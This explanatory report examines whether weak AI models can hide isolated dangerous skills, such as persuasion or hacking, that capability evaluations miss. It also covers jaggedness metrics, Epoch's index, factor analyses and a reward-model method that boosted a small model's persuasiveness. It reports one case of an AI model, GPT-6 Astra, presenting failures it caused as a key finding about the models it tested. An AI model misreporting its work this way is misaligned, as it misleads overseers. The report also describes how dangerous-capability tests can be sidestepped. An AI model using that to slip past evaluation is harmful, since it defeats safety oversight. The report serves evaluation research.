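# Isolated dangerous skills in otherwise weak AI models, and how capability evaluations can miss them

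## What an isolated dangerous skill is and how AI models are tested for danger

An isolated dangerous skill is an ability to do harm that far exceeds an AI model's other abilities. Such a model might write clumsy code and fail at school mathematics, yet persuade people to hand over their savings more effectively than a professional swindler. AI models learn their abilities from data, and developers discover those abilities largely through testing. Tests for dangerous skills take expert time and money, so developers and governments spend most of both on the largest and most capable models, and on a short list of risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A harmful skill in an otherwise mediocre model could go untested because the model is not among the most capable and the skill is not on the list. It is not known whether such skills occur or whether anyone would notice one.

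### Uneven abilities

A capability profile is a model's levels of ability across many separate skills. Researchers call a profile "jagged" or "spiky" when it is strange by human standards, as many are. In the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner describes how models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered around half of the PhD-level questions in GPQA but struggled to say whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

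Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure the unevenness of a model's skills. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The result, z = (x − μ) / σ, is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against an expert human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so z is 1.99, roughly the top 3% of the experts. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, and z is −1.02, roughly the bottom 16%. A model's "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of its z-scores, which is 1.50 for these two tasks. The index drops to 0.91 for the later Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because it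 did better on the puzzles.

Morris and colleagues cap z at a limit such as 3 so that a single extreme result does not dominate the index. The cap also hides how extreme the result was, which a safety tester would want to know about a dangerous skill.

In this report, "superhuman" means better than the best humans tested at the same task. Its meaning therefore depends on who was tested, since a model that beats random members of the public at persuasion may lose to a trial lawyer. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a well-known scale of AI ability that is stricter. Its top level means outperforming 100% of humans, which nobody can check directly outside games and a few exact sciences.

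To tell whether a skill is out of line with a model's overall ability, one has to compare the model with other models rather than with people. A general capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. That number can be used to predict the model's score on a particular skill. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one, and an isolated skill is one with a large positive residual. This method can give a different result from comparison with people. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its day, may be superhuman at programming and have a residual near zero, because its overall ability predicts that level of skill. A weak model, meaning one well below the frontier in overall ability, may have a large residual in chemistry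 even if it knows less of the subject than a second-year student.

A chess engine is an extreme but harmless example of an isolated skill. Stockfish, a free program that runs on an ordinary phone, has an estimated rating of 3650. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Engines and humans are rated in separate pools, so the comparison is loose, but if the 768-point gap is taken at face value, the standard rating formula predicts that Carlsen would score about 1.2 points in a hundred games against Stockfish. Yet Stockfish cannot write a sentence or add up a bill. Nobody finds this alarming or surprising, because winning at chess hurts no one and Stockfish's developers set out to build a chess player.

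### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Discussions of narrow but dangerous AI tend to slide between three situations, and evidence about one often says little about the others.

A small general model may chat, summarise and write code at a level that frontier models passed long ago, yet be exceptional at one skill. Its general score doesn't reveal that skill, and its developer may see no reason to pay for a full set of safety tests.

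A specialised model is good at one field because its developers built it for that field. Examples include Stockfish and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. A general index is a poor measure of such a program, which cannot take most of the tests that make up the index. However, the field in which it is strong is already known. Everyone knows which field to examine in a specialised biological model, but it is unclear whether anyone is required to examine it.

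A frontier model may have one skill that is even stronger than its other, already strong, skills. Such a model will almost certainly go through extensive testing. The danger is that the skill appears earlier than anyone planned for, or that the tests don't cover it.

AlphaFold shows that a system can be superhuman at one task without having general ability, but not that such an ability can appear in a small chatbot without anyone planning it. Similarly, recent experiments found that frontier models were more persuasive than human experts, but these results don't show how persuasive a much weaker model could be.

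### From threat to decision

The usual tool for finding harmful skills is the dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) established much of the current approach. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning. It also distinguishes what a model can do from its propensity, meaning how often it does it. Capability tests don't measure propensity. The paper's rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself.

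*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses an example from computer security to show how to design an evaluation. In the example, a decision maker wants to know whether an AI system would let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

1. Evaluators write down a threat scenario: who would do the harm, to what, and which part of the work the model would take over. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes this as an iterative process, usually with experts in the field.
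2. They turn the scenario into a task. Nobody can let a model loose on a real power station, so the task is a stand-in, for instance a practice network with known flaws.
3. They try to get the model's best performance. This step, elicitation, covers the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and sometimes extra training. It can change the result a great deal. GPT-3 had been in use for many months, Shevlane and colleagues point out, before researchers found that having it write out intermediate steps greatly improved its answers.
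4. They score the result against a baseline, such as what the same software developers manage without the model.
5. They compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own rules require extra safeguards.
6. Someone decides. The developer may release the model, restrict it, guard its files more closely, or delay or pause further training.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* puts the decision first in planning, although it is made last, because the scenario and the threshold both depend on what the decision maker is choosing between. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these assessments look for capabilities that the developer specified beforehand, so a skill for which nobody wrote a scenario is not tested or scored.

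### Two premises, and a model that breaks them

A high score on such a test shows that the model has the capability, but a low score is harder to interpret. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identify two premises that safety arguments often rely on when scores are low. One is that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. The other is that weaker forms of a dangerous capability, which they call precursors, will appear early enough for evaluators to notice them. They doubt both premises. In their view, tests establish only a lower bound on ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance.

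An invented example shows how an isolated skill could make each premise fail. Suppose a developer cheaply trains a small chat model called Finch for online sales, rewarding conversations that end in a purchase. On a general capability index, Finch scores about the same as models released two years earlier. Suppose also that models at this level score about 30 out of 100 on a persuasion test, and the best human persuaders tested score 75. In a long conversation, Finch would score 85, which is a residual of 55 points above the score expected from its general capability.

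Finch's developer runs a simple persuasion test in which Finch writes a single message on each of twenty topics. Finch is good at adjusting to what the other person says, but a single message gives it nothing to adjust to, and it scores 31. Applying the first premise, the developer concludes that Finch cannot manipulate people. The conclusion looks solid because the score matches the prediction from the general index. A score of 5 or 60 would have prompted someone to check the set-up. Choosing an unsuitable format is a realistic mistake. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a pooled analysis of seven persuasion studies in which the results varied widely, partly according to whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a one-off message.

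Finch's history contradicts the second premise. The previous version scored 29 in every format, including long conversations, and the whole skill appeared with one round of sales training. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can happen. The time between a precursor skill and the dangerous one may be shorter than the time between scheduled tests, or the two skills may appear together because they have the same cause. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the opposite assumption, "approximate continuity", which means that abilities do not jump without warning. That assumption could hold for general ability even if a single skill jumps.

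The precursor may also have appeared in an earlier version that nobody fully tested, because its general scores were too low to prompt a full evaluation. The condition that prompts one is called the testing trigger, and it is often based on general ability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, has developers below the frontier start with cheap preliminary tests and includes a general capability threshold. This is a sensible way to save resources on most weak models, but in Finch's case nobody would have looked for the precursor.

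### Where the worry came from

Persuasion was an early example of the problem. In the subtitle of *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether an AI takeover could happen "without AGI or agency". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as broadly capable as a person. Kokotajlo labelled the piece speculation and expected progress to be slow, with defences improving alongside the tools.

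The version of this idea that most people know came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In a social media post on 25 October 2023, he wrote that he expected AI to become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Fox News reported the post the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023).

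Altman's forecast is only that AI will reach superhuman persuasion before general superintelligence, and it does not cover weak models. General superintelligence is far beyond ordinary competence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as more capable than large organisations of people. A frontier model that persuaded better than any human and did everything else as well as a good professional would therefore fulfil the forecast.

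Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It argues that a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs a model that is strong in biology, not one that can also plan a holiday. Its examples are biological models that organisations are building on purpose and GPT-4o, a leading general model whose flattery of its users may have played a part in several suicides. It gives no example of a small general model with an unplanned skill. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also holds that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however AGI is defined, and says this is why several leading companies tie their safeguards to specific capabilities.

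### The case for expecting danger to follow general ability

Many researchers expect dangerous skills to rise with overall ability. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that results on dangerous capability tests will often correlate with a model's overall capabilities, and that near-term extreme risks would be concentrated in frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) raised the hope of predicting a model's dangerous capabilities from its training data, algorithm and computing power before anyone trained it. If skills do rise together that closely, cases like Finch are rare exceptions, and testing the strongest models first is a good use of limited effort.

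Morris and colleagues also argue that models with weak general abilities are less likely to have a serious effect on society, however strong their best skills are. Planning a biological attack or carrying out a computer intrusion takes a combination of reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field, and a model with a single strong skill lacks most of that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar point about loss of control, using the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but still poses a negligible risk of that kind because it only drives.

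This is persuasive for an AI system acting alone but much less so for misuse, because, as Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge, the user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes provide the capabilities the model lacks. A fraudster using Finch, for example, needs no help with planning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the middle position that a narrow capability becomes consequential when it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision, and that several moderate abilities can also do damage in a suitable combination.

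Morris and colleagues argue that dangerous skills become more likely as a model's general ability rises, but that anyone who tracks only general ability may be surprised by a skill far above it. This leaves open how rare such skills are in generally weak models, which has to be measured. Their own worked example covers only mathematics and visual puzzles, neither of which is dangerous.

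## How well a model's overall score predicts its separate skills

If overall scores predicted separate skills perfectly, a low overall score would rule out every dangerous skill, and a model like Finch could not exist. Researchers have mostly measured how well overall scores predict results on mathematics, programming and science questions, because many models have published scores on these. They have far less data on persuasion and other social skills.

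### How Epoch AI fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats models much as an examining board treats candidates who sat different papers. Some models have taken hard benchmarks and others easy ones, so a plain average of their scores would be unfair. Epoch instead assumes that a model's success depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give the standard formula, which comes from human testing:

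p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance of a right answer, θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. Krumdick and colleagues apply the formula to single questions, while Epoch fits a curve of the same shape to scores on whole benchmarks.

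Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together from the table of scores, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

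Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts a score of 18% for a model with an index of 130 and 62% for a model with an index of 150. If the first model actually scores 62%, its residual is 44 percentage points. In index points, the gap is 20, because the model performs on this benchmark like one with an index of 150.

Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index, so residuals of this second kind are easy to calculate. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. The residuals are +4 and −2 for Astra and +3 for Fable, which are small compared with the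 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They slightly understate the differences because the mathematics and software benchmarks also feed into the general index and pull it towards the separate scores.

### How closely the benchmarks agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores behind the index with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark, which makes it a measure of general ability. The second was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to office and computer-use tasks and negative weight to video, visual puzzles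 and the hardest mathematics. The title calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch could not distinguish the remaining components from noise.

The other half of the variance mixes real unevenness with measurement error, and the analysis does not show how much of each there is. The analysis would also tend to miss an isolated skill, because most models have not been tested on most benchmarks, and Epoch filled in each missing score using the scores of the five most similar models. If a model were unexpectedly good at a benchmark it was never tested on, this method would give it an ordinary score like those of the similar models.

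Another measure of agreement is rank correlation, which shows how closely two benchmarks match in the order they put models in. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, but its notes on method swap these two figures. Correlations between individual benchmarks and the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These are somewhat inflated because each benchmark is used to calculate the ECI.

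Krumdick and colleagues ran a harder test by predicting scores that a model had not yet produced. They collected the answers of 65 models to about 110,000 questions from 163 tasks. They then took models that were new to their prediction program, gave it 16 answers from each, and used it to predict the models' scores on 112 other tasks. The predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

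The average error of 7 points is weaker evidence against isolated skills than it looks, because an average can hide one large miss. A model could score 50 points higher than predicted on one task and within 7 points of the prediction on the other 111, and the average error could still be about 7. The program also had dozens of other models' results on those 112 tasks, and nobody has comparable records for a harmful skill that developers have never tested. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

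Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied a population closer to the one at issue here: more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Many were variants that contributors had made by retraining or merging a few base models. The researchers compared six accounts of how the benchmark scores are related. One of the best was a "bifactor" structure, in which each answer depends on a general ability plus a separate ability specific to that benchmark. It scored 0.95 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on unseen data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. General ability alone scored 0.90, so it accounted for most of the predictive accuracy, but the benchmark-specific abilities improved it further. They also found that gains from model size on one benchmark can be accompanied by losses on another.

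### Taking out the release date

Benchmark scores correlate partly because the models being compared were released years apart. A model from 2019 is worse than a model from 2025 at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks that include both will rank them in the same order. Epoch points out that scores for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which raises the correlations. Correlations tend to be lower for a benchmark that covers only a year of releases, because the models are closer in ability and other benchmarks are more likely to rank them differently.

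Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73, and release date accounts for half the variation in scores on each. Among models released at the same time, the correlation is then (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.46. The lower figure is the relevant one for a safety tester deciding which of this month's releases to examine.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made the adjustment on real data, using scores for 96 settings of frontier models on the same twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard snapshot of 6 July 2026. Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variation that benchmarks share. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of this shared variation, and models' scores on it closely tracked their release dates. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of the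 fall is very uncertain because there are so few models, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a drop of 33. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per setting, the drop was 24 points.

One general factor remained after the adjustment for date, and it was the only factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in the scores of 29 models and another that found eight in the scores of 60, and notes that the number depends on both the data and the rule for deciding when to stop extracting factors. Zhu also describes Ryan Kearns's analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which adjusted for model size instead of date and found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

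In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) grouped models by period and analyzed each group separately. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among models from the next six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This could mean that models' skill profiles are becoming more uneven as developers adopt different training methods. But the last period contains four models, and Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor.

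These percentages don't measure how common isolated skills are, because factor analysis excludes variation unique to a single benchmark before calculating them. A skill that appears on only one test is part of that excluded variation, so a first factor could account for 100% of the shared variation even if many models had such skills.

### How large a gap chance alone would produce

The correlations give a rough idea of how far a model's score on one skill can be from what its general index predicts. If both measures are scaled so that the average model is at 0 and one standard deviation is 1, the best straight-line prediction of the skill score is r times the index, where r is the correlation between them. The differences between actual and predicted scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). This is 0.44 at r = 0.9, the median for Epoch's benchmarks. At r = 0.46, the lowest, it is 0.89,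 so knowing the index reduces the spread by only about a tenth.

Zhu's data can be used to check the first figure. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of paid professional work from the average of the other eleven benchmarks, so no score was used to predict itself. The average explained 77% of the variance, and the typical prediction error was 0.47 standard deviations.

Estimating the most extreme residual requires assuming a distribution. If the residuals are normally distributed, the largest among 100 models will on average be about 2.5 times their standard deviation. The table below gives this value for four correlations. It also shows what a weak model, one standard deviation below average on the index, would score on the skill if it had this residual, alongside the expected score of a frontier model two standard deviations above average.

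| Correlation with the index | Standard deviation of residuals | Largest of 100 residuals | Weak model's score with that residual | Frontier model's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.70 | −0.26 | 1.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 0.19 | 1.80 |
| 0.73 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| 0.46 | 0.89 | 2.23 | 1.77 | 0.92 |

When a skill's correlation with overall score is 0.9, even the luckiest weak model is only slightly above average at that skill and far behind the frontier, so anyone who tested the frontier model would already have seen a stronger version of it. At a correlation of 0.46, the luckiest weak model outperforms a typical frontier model. The two perform equally well at about 0.64. Whether it is safe to test only the strongest models therefore depends heavily on the skill, and a high median correlation across benchmarks doesn't show that it is safe for a dangerous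 skill that is one of the exceptions.

The size of the largest residual also depends on the number of skills. If a hundred models each have twenty unrelated skills, there are 2,000 residuals, and the largest will be about 3.4 standard deviations above the predicted score. Developers and hobbyists have released far more than a hundred models.

Several things could make these estimates wrong. Epoch's figures are rank correlations, while the formula needs ordinary ones, but under the normal assumption the difference is trivial (0.46 becomes 0.48). Measurement error matters more. Part of every residual is chance, so the most extreme result in a batch will usually shrink when someone repeats the test, and anyone using residuals to screen models has to allow for this. The estimates can also understate how far a skill departs from its predicted level, because the normal distribution describes accidental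 variation among models trained in broadly similar ways, not the effect of deliberately training one skill. On any chess test, Stockfish is further from a chatbot's predicted score than chance would ever put it. Finch's sales training makes it more like Stockfish than like a model with an extreme score by chance.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch offers two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for why general ability dominates. They fit the existing scores about equally well but have different consequences for isolated skills.

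In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. Epoch's example is the early period of large language models, when models trained on fairly unselected web text outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks. A purely deep world has no isolated skills. A small model that became a brilliant manipulator would also become good at mathematics, and its score on the index would rise.

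In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, is an example. Scores rise together only because customers want models that do many things and large companies can afford to work on all of them. A developer with a small budget and a single aim could therefore build an isolated skill without changing the general score.

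The contingent world is reassuring in that isolated dangerous skills would be unlikely to turn up by accident, though they would be easy to make on purpose. Companies would have to pay, as Epoch puts it, for every point of improvement on every benchmark. Finch requires something between the two worlds, where sales training improves manipulation in general but not algebra. Psychologists have a century-old explanation of human test scores that fits this middle case. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that test scores correlate because of a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that they would also correlate if each test drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. On Thomson's account, training improves the skills that overlap with it and leaves distant ones unchanged.

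Epoch regards the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding (programming work that a model carries out over many steps), and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is also some evidence for this view, though Epoch notes that they might buy such data even if its benefits spread widely. A better test would be to measure an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and see whether it correlates with the index. This is hard because outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model.

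### Skills that the benchmarks leave out

The published correlations cover only the skills that people have chosen to measure, and people choose those skills with commercial use in mind. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. The twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in its first component cover science questions, programming, mathematics, general reasoning, games and computer-aided design. To compare benchmarks, Epoch sorted them into Math, Coding, Reasoning and Other.

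A newer test has an explicitly commercial aim. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable. The fields include chip design, finance, law and software engineering, as well as cybersecurity and biology, where misuse is a worry. They don't include persuasion, negotiation or deception.

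Developers watch these benchmarks and train for them. If the contingent explanation is even partly right, the benchmarks correlate highly in part because developers have worked to improve all of them at once, so we can't assume that a skill outside the set would correlate as strongly. It might, and researchers have studied how persuasion in particular changes with model size. Social skills are scarce in the index partly because Epoch's method needs scores between 0 and 1. This excludes benchmarks that produce chess-style ratings from head-to-head contests, a natural way to test debating or bargaining.

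The closest thing to a social test in Zhu's data is τ²-Bench, which evaluates AI agents in conversation. Its results differed slightly from those of the other three benchmarks of paid work. It had the weakest link to the factor they shared, and it stood apart when Zhu grouped benchmarks by similarity. But its results were very uncertain, and helping a user through a task is very different from manipulating that user, so the difference is at most a reason to collect more data.

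### Two cases at the frontier

In two investigations in 2026, Epoch compared frontier models with the work of its own staff and with the past trend in hacking ability, rather than using the general index.

Epoch tested models on tasks that its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place in the first round, at 65%. Their nearly equal ECI scores would predict a tie. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of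 the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

For the next round, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the successors of both leaders. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two models at the top of the ECI. A model can therefore rank first on the index without doing work that is good enough for an employer.

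Epoch's tasks came from a single organisation, while GDPx covers a wider range of fields. In November, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx but found it poor at software engineering. A model can therefore be weak in one field despite a high overall result, and a model that scores low overall could likewise have a strong field.

The other investigation concerned hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted access to the model. Sceptics suspected that the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months,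 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Most of those benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into an attack. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview had improved as much at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Finding and exploiting flaws, which sound like parts of one skill, had apparently advanced by different amounts.

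Some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview came from benchmarks that were too easy. Both it and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on several of them, so those benchmarks could not show a clear difference. Some evaluators had also tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The gap between the two models became clear once evaluators ran the April version on harder tests. A tester looking for an isolated skill in a weak model could have the same problem if the test was designed for weak models.

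Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, but it would have a large residual only if it were further ahead in hacking than in general ability. The finding does show that a dangerous skill can arrive months before a forecaster would expect it, in a model that its developer was already testing closely. The evidence on weak models is thinner and concerns a different part of the skill, recognising flaws. Epoch cites the security startup AISLE, which reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, but small models may be closer to the frontier at this task than their general scores would lead one to expect.

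## How a small model can gain one strong skill

If Epoch's contingent explanation is right, a team with a small budget could improve one skill of a weak model without changing the others. The largest test of that idea concerns political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities made a small, free model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A modified GPT-4o helped the small model at every turn of the conversation, so it is unclear how much of the skill was the small model's own.

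### Three experiments on British opinion

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The researchers paid 42,357 UK adults through an online survey platform, and some took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. One statement was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then had a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a harmless topic such as cats or dogs. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 statements.

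GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a single 200-word message and by about 3 points more in a conversation. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

In the first experiment, no model had special training in persuasion, and the small ones were not very persuasive. Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), shifted people's views by 1.24 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Llama 3.1 8B, a free model from Meta with eight billion parameters, shifted them by 5.2 points, and the version with 405 billion parameters shifted them by 8.7.

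### Choosing the most persuasive reply

For the second experiment the researchers tried two ways of making the Llama models more persuasive. One was fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, in this case 9,270 conversations that had shifted people's opinions more than expected. The other was to have a second model, called a reward model, choose among possible replies:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, with each participant's opinion before and after.
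2. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the part so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. The copy also had to predict the person's next message and how they would rate the conversation, which made it less likely to memorise its examples.
3. In the new conversations, Llama wrote 12 candidate replies each time the participant sent a message.
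4. The reward model scored all 12, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The table gives the effects in the second experiment, in percentage points. The third experiment used 20 candidates per turn, but only with commercial models, which the researchers could not fine-tune in the same way.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
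| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | – | 8.09 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | – | 8.40 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | – | 11.50 | – |

Selection increased the small Llama's effect by half. This made the effect about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, given a margin of error of about a point on each figure, and larger than that of the plain 405B model, which took roughly fifty times as much computing power to train. Size alone predicted an effect of 5 to 6 points, so this is a large residual by the standard of the previous section.

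It did not make the small Llama one of the most persuasive models of its time. GPT-4.5 was about 2.5 points ahead, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.76 in the third experiment. The study also cannot show that any of these models was superhuman, because no human persuaders took part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a direct contest between AI and human persuaders.

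Selection also leaves the small model's parameters unchanged. Llama's scores would therefore have stayed the same on both a general capability index and a persuasion test run without the reward model. An evaluator would have to test Llama together with the reward model to find the extra three points.

### Whose skill it was

A little arithmetic shows what each model contributed. Suppose the persuasiveness of Llama's 12 candidates varies with a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with the candidates' true persuasiveness. If both are normally distributed, the chosen reply will on average be better than a typical one by

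gain = 1.63 × r × σ

The 1.63 is the distance, in standard deviations, between the best of 12 random draws and the average. For 20 draws it is only 1.87, so extra candidates soon stop helping much. The value of σ depends on Llama, which has to write at least one good reply for the reward model to find, and r depends on the reward model. If r is zero, the choice is random, and 12 candidates are no better than one.

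The formula may also explain why selection did so little for the commercial models, which gained 0.63 points on average over two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues think these models' replies to a given message may be too similar, which would make σ small.

In the small Llama's case, the ability to tell which reply would persuade a person came from GPT-4o and from tens of thousands of conversations with real people. The researchers also tried to put the skill into Llama itself by fine-tuning it, but this added only 0.26 points across the two Llama models, which could easily be chance. The training examples were good, since the researchers had excluded conversations by the least persuasive models, including Llama 8B's own. But they tried only one form of fine-tuning and never trained Llama on the reward model's scores, so a model that size may still be able to learn the skill.

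The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that "very small, widely-available models can be fine-tuned" to match massive proprietary ones. The data support a narrower claim, since the smallest model trained for persuasion had eight billion parameters and matched only GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4o. It did so with a method other than fine-tuning, which failed.

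The paper warns that people with little computing power of their own could use these methods to build highly persuasive systems. They would still need a great many recorded conversations and, to copy the method exactly, access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which OpenAI can refuse. However, the researchers regard their result as a lower bound, because all 12 candidates followed the same rhetorical strategy and a reward model that could also choose between strategies would probably do better.

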